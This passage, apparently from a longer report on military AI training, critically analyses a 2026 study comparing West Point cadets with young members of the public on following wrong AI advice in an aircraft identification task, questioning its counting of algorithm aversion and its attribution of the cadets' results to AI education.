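Including fewer right answers would shorten the test, but if half the answers contained errors, people might become more suspicious than they are at work. Fifty answers at two minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is short compared with a six-month course.

Even this test would measure learning rather than behaviour on the job. The Pentagon could measure behaviour by auditing real documents, much as a law firm did after *Johnson v. Dunn*. Michael gives the example of a yearly report to Congress that staff can draft with AI in five hours instead of 200. Auditors could randomly sample such reports from trained and untrained offices, compare them with the papers they summarise, and count the remaining errors. They would also need the chatbot's drafts, because the finished reports wouldn't show how many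 correct passages people had removed.

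## West Point cadets and the public on the same target identification task

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft identification task from the nine-country survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They counted how often cadets followed wrong advice from an AI, which the published evaluations of military AI courses did not do. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young members of the public. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, which may explain the result at least as well as anything they had learned about AI.

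The cadets did the task in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and 45% completed the task. For comparison, the researchers used the 702 respondents to the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

### What cadets learn about AI

All cadets take a computing course called CY105, usually in their first year. It covers the strengths and weaknesses of AI and its social, ethical and military consequences, according to *Embracing the Future* (Grazier, 2025). Since spring 2024, the final project has asked cadets to use generative AI to make something that neither the cadet nor the AI could have made alone. One cadet used AI to program a rat-hunting robot, and another played a cello duet with an AI that composed and played the other half. A required philosophy course also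 includes a lab on the ethics of autonomous weapons.

Cadets who aren't majoring in engineering or computing take another course, CY305, usually in their third year. *Teaching in the Age of AI* (Callahan, Salmento and Petty, 2026) describes how its teachers rebuilt it for 2024–25. Cadets may use a chatbot for small tasks, such as finding a bug in part of a program, but they must break the problem down themselves, record the exact prompt and explain how they used the output. One lesson covers AI ethics in military situations. More of the grade now comes from supervised work in class, where average scores were in the mid-80s, above the academy's benchmark of 80%. Most cadets who answered a survey said they had learned more. Neither result shows whether they got better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers.

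Some of the academy's AI teaching came too late for the cadets in the study. AI105, a required introduction, starts with the class of 2029, which had not yet arrived (West Point, *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). A series of courses in AI and data engineering starts with the class of 2028 (West Point, *GY29 Redbook Appendix A*, 2025). West Point (2025) also tells cadets to fact-check generative AI, in guidance last updated four months after the survey. The cadets were at least 21, so many had probably taken CY105 before its 2024 redesign. Kahn and colleagues don't report which courses each cadet had taken.

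Most of this teaching covers chatbots, programming and ethics. None of these accounts describes cadets practising with a decision-support system that recommends an answer and is sometimes wrong, like the one in the experiment.

### Following wrong advice

As in 2022, people could change their first answer after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues count someone as following the advice if they switched their answer to match it. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

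| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The predicted rates in the last row cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the comparison group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p-value about .01), but it is based on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

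Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. The comparison group switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the comparison group, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

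Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it did not help the cadets here, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right regardless of the description. This behaviour does not require a West Point education, since respondents in the full 2022 sample, which included people of all ages and levels of education, also switched significantly more often for the well-tested adviser.

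### How the study counted rejected advice

The cadets seem to have rejected correct advice as often as the comparison group did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to follow correct advice. They also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their figures for aversion appear to include people who agreed with the AI from the start.

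The number of rounds gives this away. Four of the nine equally likely kinds of round had AI advice, so the five easier rounds should have produced about this many cases:

Comparison group: 702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560

Cadets: 236 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

The study's totals, 1,592 for the comparison group and 516 for the cadets, are so close to the numbers of easier rounds with AI advice that they must include nearly all of those rounds, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer. If half of the advice was right, the comparison group "rejected" 718 of about 796 right recommendations (90%), and the cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 (89%).

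Many of the people the study counted as algorithm averse had probably already given the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. That was a good decision, but the study counted it as aversion because they did not switch. By the same rule, someone who mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, saw the AI make the same mistake and kept her answer would count as having correctly rejected wrong advice.

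We can make a rough correction by assuming people's first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the comparison group. The table shows estimates of what people did when the AI contradicted them.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that contradicted the first answer | 59 rounds | 382 rounds |
| Adopted | 29 (49%) | 78 (20%) |
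| Wrong advice that contradicted the first answer | 199 rounds | 414 rounds |
| Adopted | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |

These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. They imply that the comparison group adopted wrong advice more often than right advice, which would be odd, but most of that difference disappears if 53% of the recommendations were right instead of 50%. The group would then have adopted 31% of the right advice and 37% of the wrong advice. The cadets' first answers were also probably right less than 77% of the time, because the practice rounds were easier. If those answers were right 65% of the time, the cadets would have adopted 32% of the right advice and 12% of the wrong advice.

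Under all of these assumptions, the cadets could tell right advice from wrong to some extent and the comparison group could not. This reflects better on the cadets than the paper's own result, because it suggests they were better at judging the advice and not just more cautious. The researchers could settle this by publishing the results for only the rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer.

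### Enthusiasm, worry and accuracy

After the ten rounds, people said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. The table gives net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
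| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the comparison group, and less likely to think it was more accurate than people. These differences do not show in the trust score, which combines the statements into one scale from 0 to 1. Cadets averaged 0.61 and the comparison group 0.59. An evaluator who saw only those scores would have expected the two groups to rely on AI about equally. In the regression, the trust score also did not predict who followed wrong advice.

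Doubt about AI's accuracy seems a more promising explanation for the cadets' behaviour, but the task itself may have caused that doubt. People answered these questions just after seeing an adviser, often an AI, that was wrong about half the time. Cadets could often recognise its mistakes, while most of the comparison group were close to guessing and so were less likely to notice them. The cadets may therefore have rejected wrong advice because they knew the right answer, then rated AI as less accurate because they had just seen it make mistakes.

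*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), an article on the US military news site *Defense One*, misreads some of these figures. It reports that about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about AI's dangerous consequences, but the figures of 36 and 16 are net scores. If everyone had taken a side, 68% of cadets and 58% of the comparison group would have called AI dangerous. The article also describes the adviser as a chatbot, but the adviser gave only a label, friendly or enemy, without the persuasive prose that makes a chatbot's mistakes hard to notice.

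### Did education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, though they write that they cannot definitively prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the comparison group in many ways besides their education.

The most important difference is probably skill at the task. The comparison group scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one can't check whether the AI has identified it correctly. Similarly, people who found the law school questions hard were poor judges of advice about them.

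The cadets still followed less wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But five questions with two possible answers each are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment removes only part of the difference in skill. The way the study counted errors could also hide the effect of skill. Suppose one person's first answers are right half the time, and she gives in to 36% of the wrong advice that contradicts her. She will switch in 18% of all rounds with wrong advice. Another person is right 80% of the time and gives in to only 22.5% of the wrong advice that contradicts her. Wrong advice contradicts her more often because her first answer is right more often, so she also switches in 18% of rounds. Both would have the same error rate in the regression, even though the second person is much better at resisting bad advice.

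The results for human advisers also count against the idea that AI lessons made cadets switch less often. Cadets switched 46% less often than the comparison group after advice from an algorithm (6.5% of rounds against 12.1%), and 45% less often after advice from a human analyst (6.1% against 11.1%). Lessons about the limits of AI should mainly change how people treat AI. A similar reduction for both advisers is more likely to come from skill, or from a habit of sticking to a decision. Military training may well encourage that habit, in which case some of the difference would come from education, but not from AI literacy instruction.

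If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background and the comparison group 0.25, and 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, which almost nobody had done in 2022. But after controlling for group, the index did not predict who followed wrong advice. The index gives as much weight to having heard about AI as to understanding it, so it could miss a useful habit that cadets had learned in class. Still, the result does not support the idea that cadets did better because they were further along the knowledge curve. On the 2022 curve, people switched most at a score very close to 0.41, though the new index weights its parts differently.

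The three years between the surveys are another problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the comparison group had probably never used a chatbot like it, while by May 2025 students everywhere had seen chatbots make things up. The researchers argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much. The first point is sound, but the second is less convincing for university-educated people under 26, who took up chatbots faster than most. The researchers also accept that wider exposure since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' higher AI scores.

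The comparison group also came from nine countries. If its members were spread evenly among those countries, fewer than 80 were American. Future officers may have cared more than the public about telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and the cadets who accepted the invitation may have been more conscientious than the 55% who did not complete the survey.

Giving the task to students at civilian American universities in the same month would have removed the differences in date and country, but not those in skill and motivation. CY305, which about 745 cadets take each year over two terms, could provide a much better test. If the academy randomly assigned cadets to a term, researchers could test everyone between the terms, when half had finished the course and half had not started. All of them would have been through the same selection and much the same military training.

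That would be enough people to detect a fairly small effect. Suppose cadets who haven't taken the course follow 10% of wrong recommendations, and those who have follow 6%. If each cadet judges ten wrong recommendations, the calculation used for the GenAI.mil test shows that each group needs about 200 cadets, and half a year's intake is more than 370.

### From cadets to the rest of the armed forces

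Defense One's headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better goes further than the paper. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, was more careful in the article. He said the study suggests that training to reduce automation bias in military personnel could be effective, and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues also call for studies of sergeants, other branches of the armed forces and later-career officers, who may be more or less prone to these errors.

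Horowitz is bolder in an interview with Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), where he recommends AI literacy for everybody. He cites experimental data as a reason to think that more knowledge tends to bring better calibration, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. The cadet study is weak support for that, since people with more background in AI made no fewer errors once the researchers controlled for group. He also worries that senior decision-makers may dismiss an algorithm because they owe their careers to their own expertise, or trust it too readily because the technology dazzles them. The cadet study can't show which is more common among senior leaders, because its participants were 23 years old on average.

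A much larger study suggests that soldiers may also reject AI advice too often. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. The cadets only labelled pictures, and might have hesitated more if their answers had decided whether to fire. Training that warns soldiers only about trusting AI too much could make this hesitation worse.

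The experiment also leaves out some forms of overreliance on AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that it measured only whether people acted on wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because a system had raised no alarm, as when a radar operator misses an incoming missile that the software did not flag. They add that a military's own procedures could require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. A well-trained officer who followed such procedures would be accepting wrong outputs because of her commanders' judgement rather than her own.
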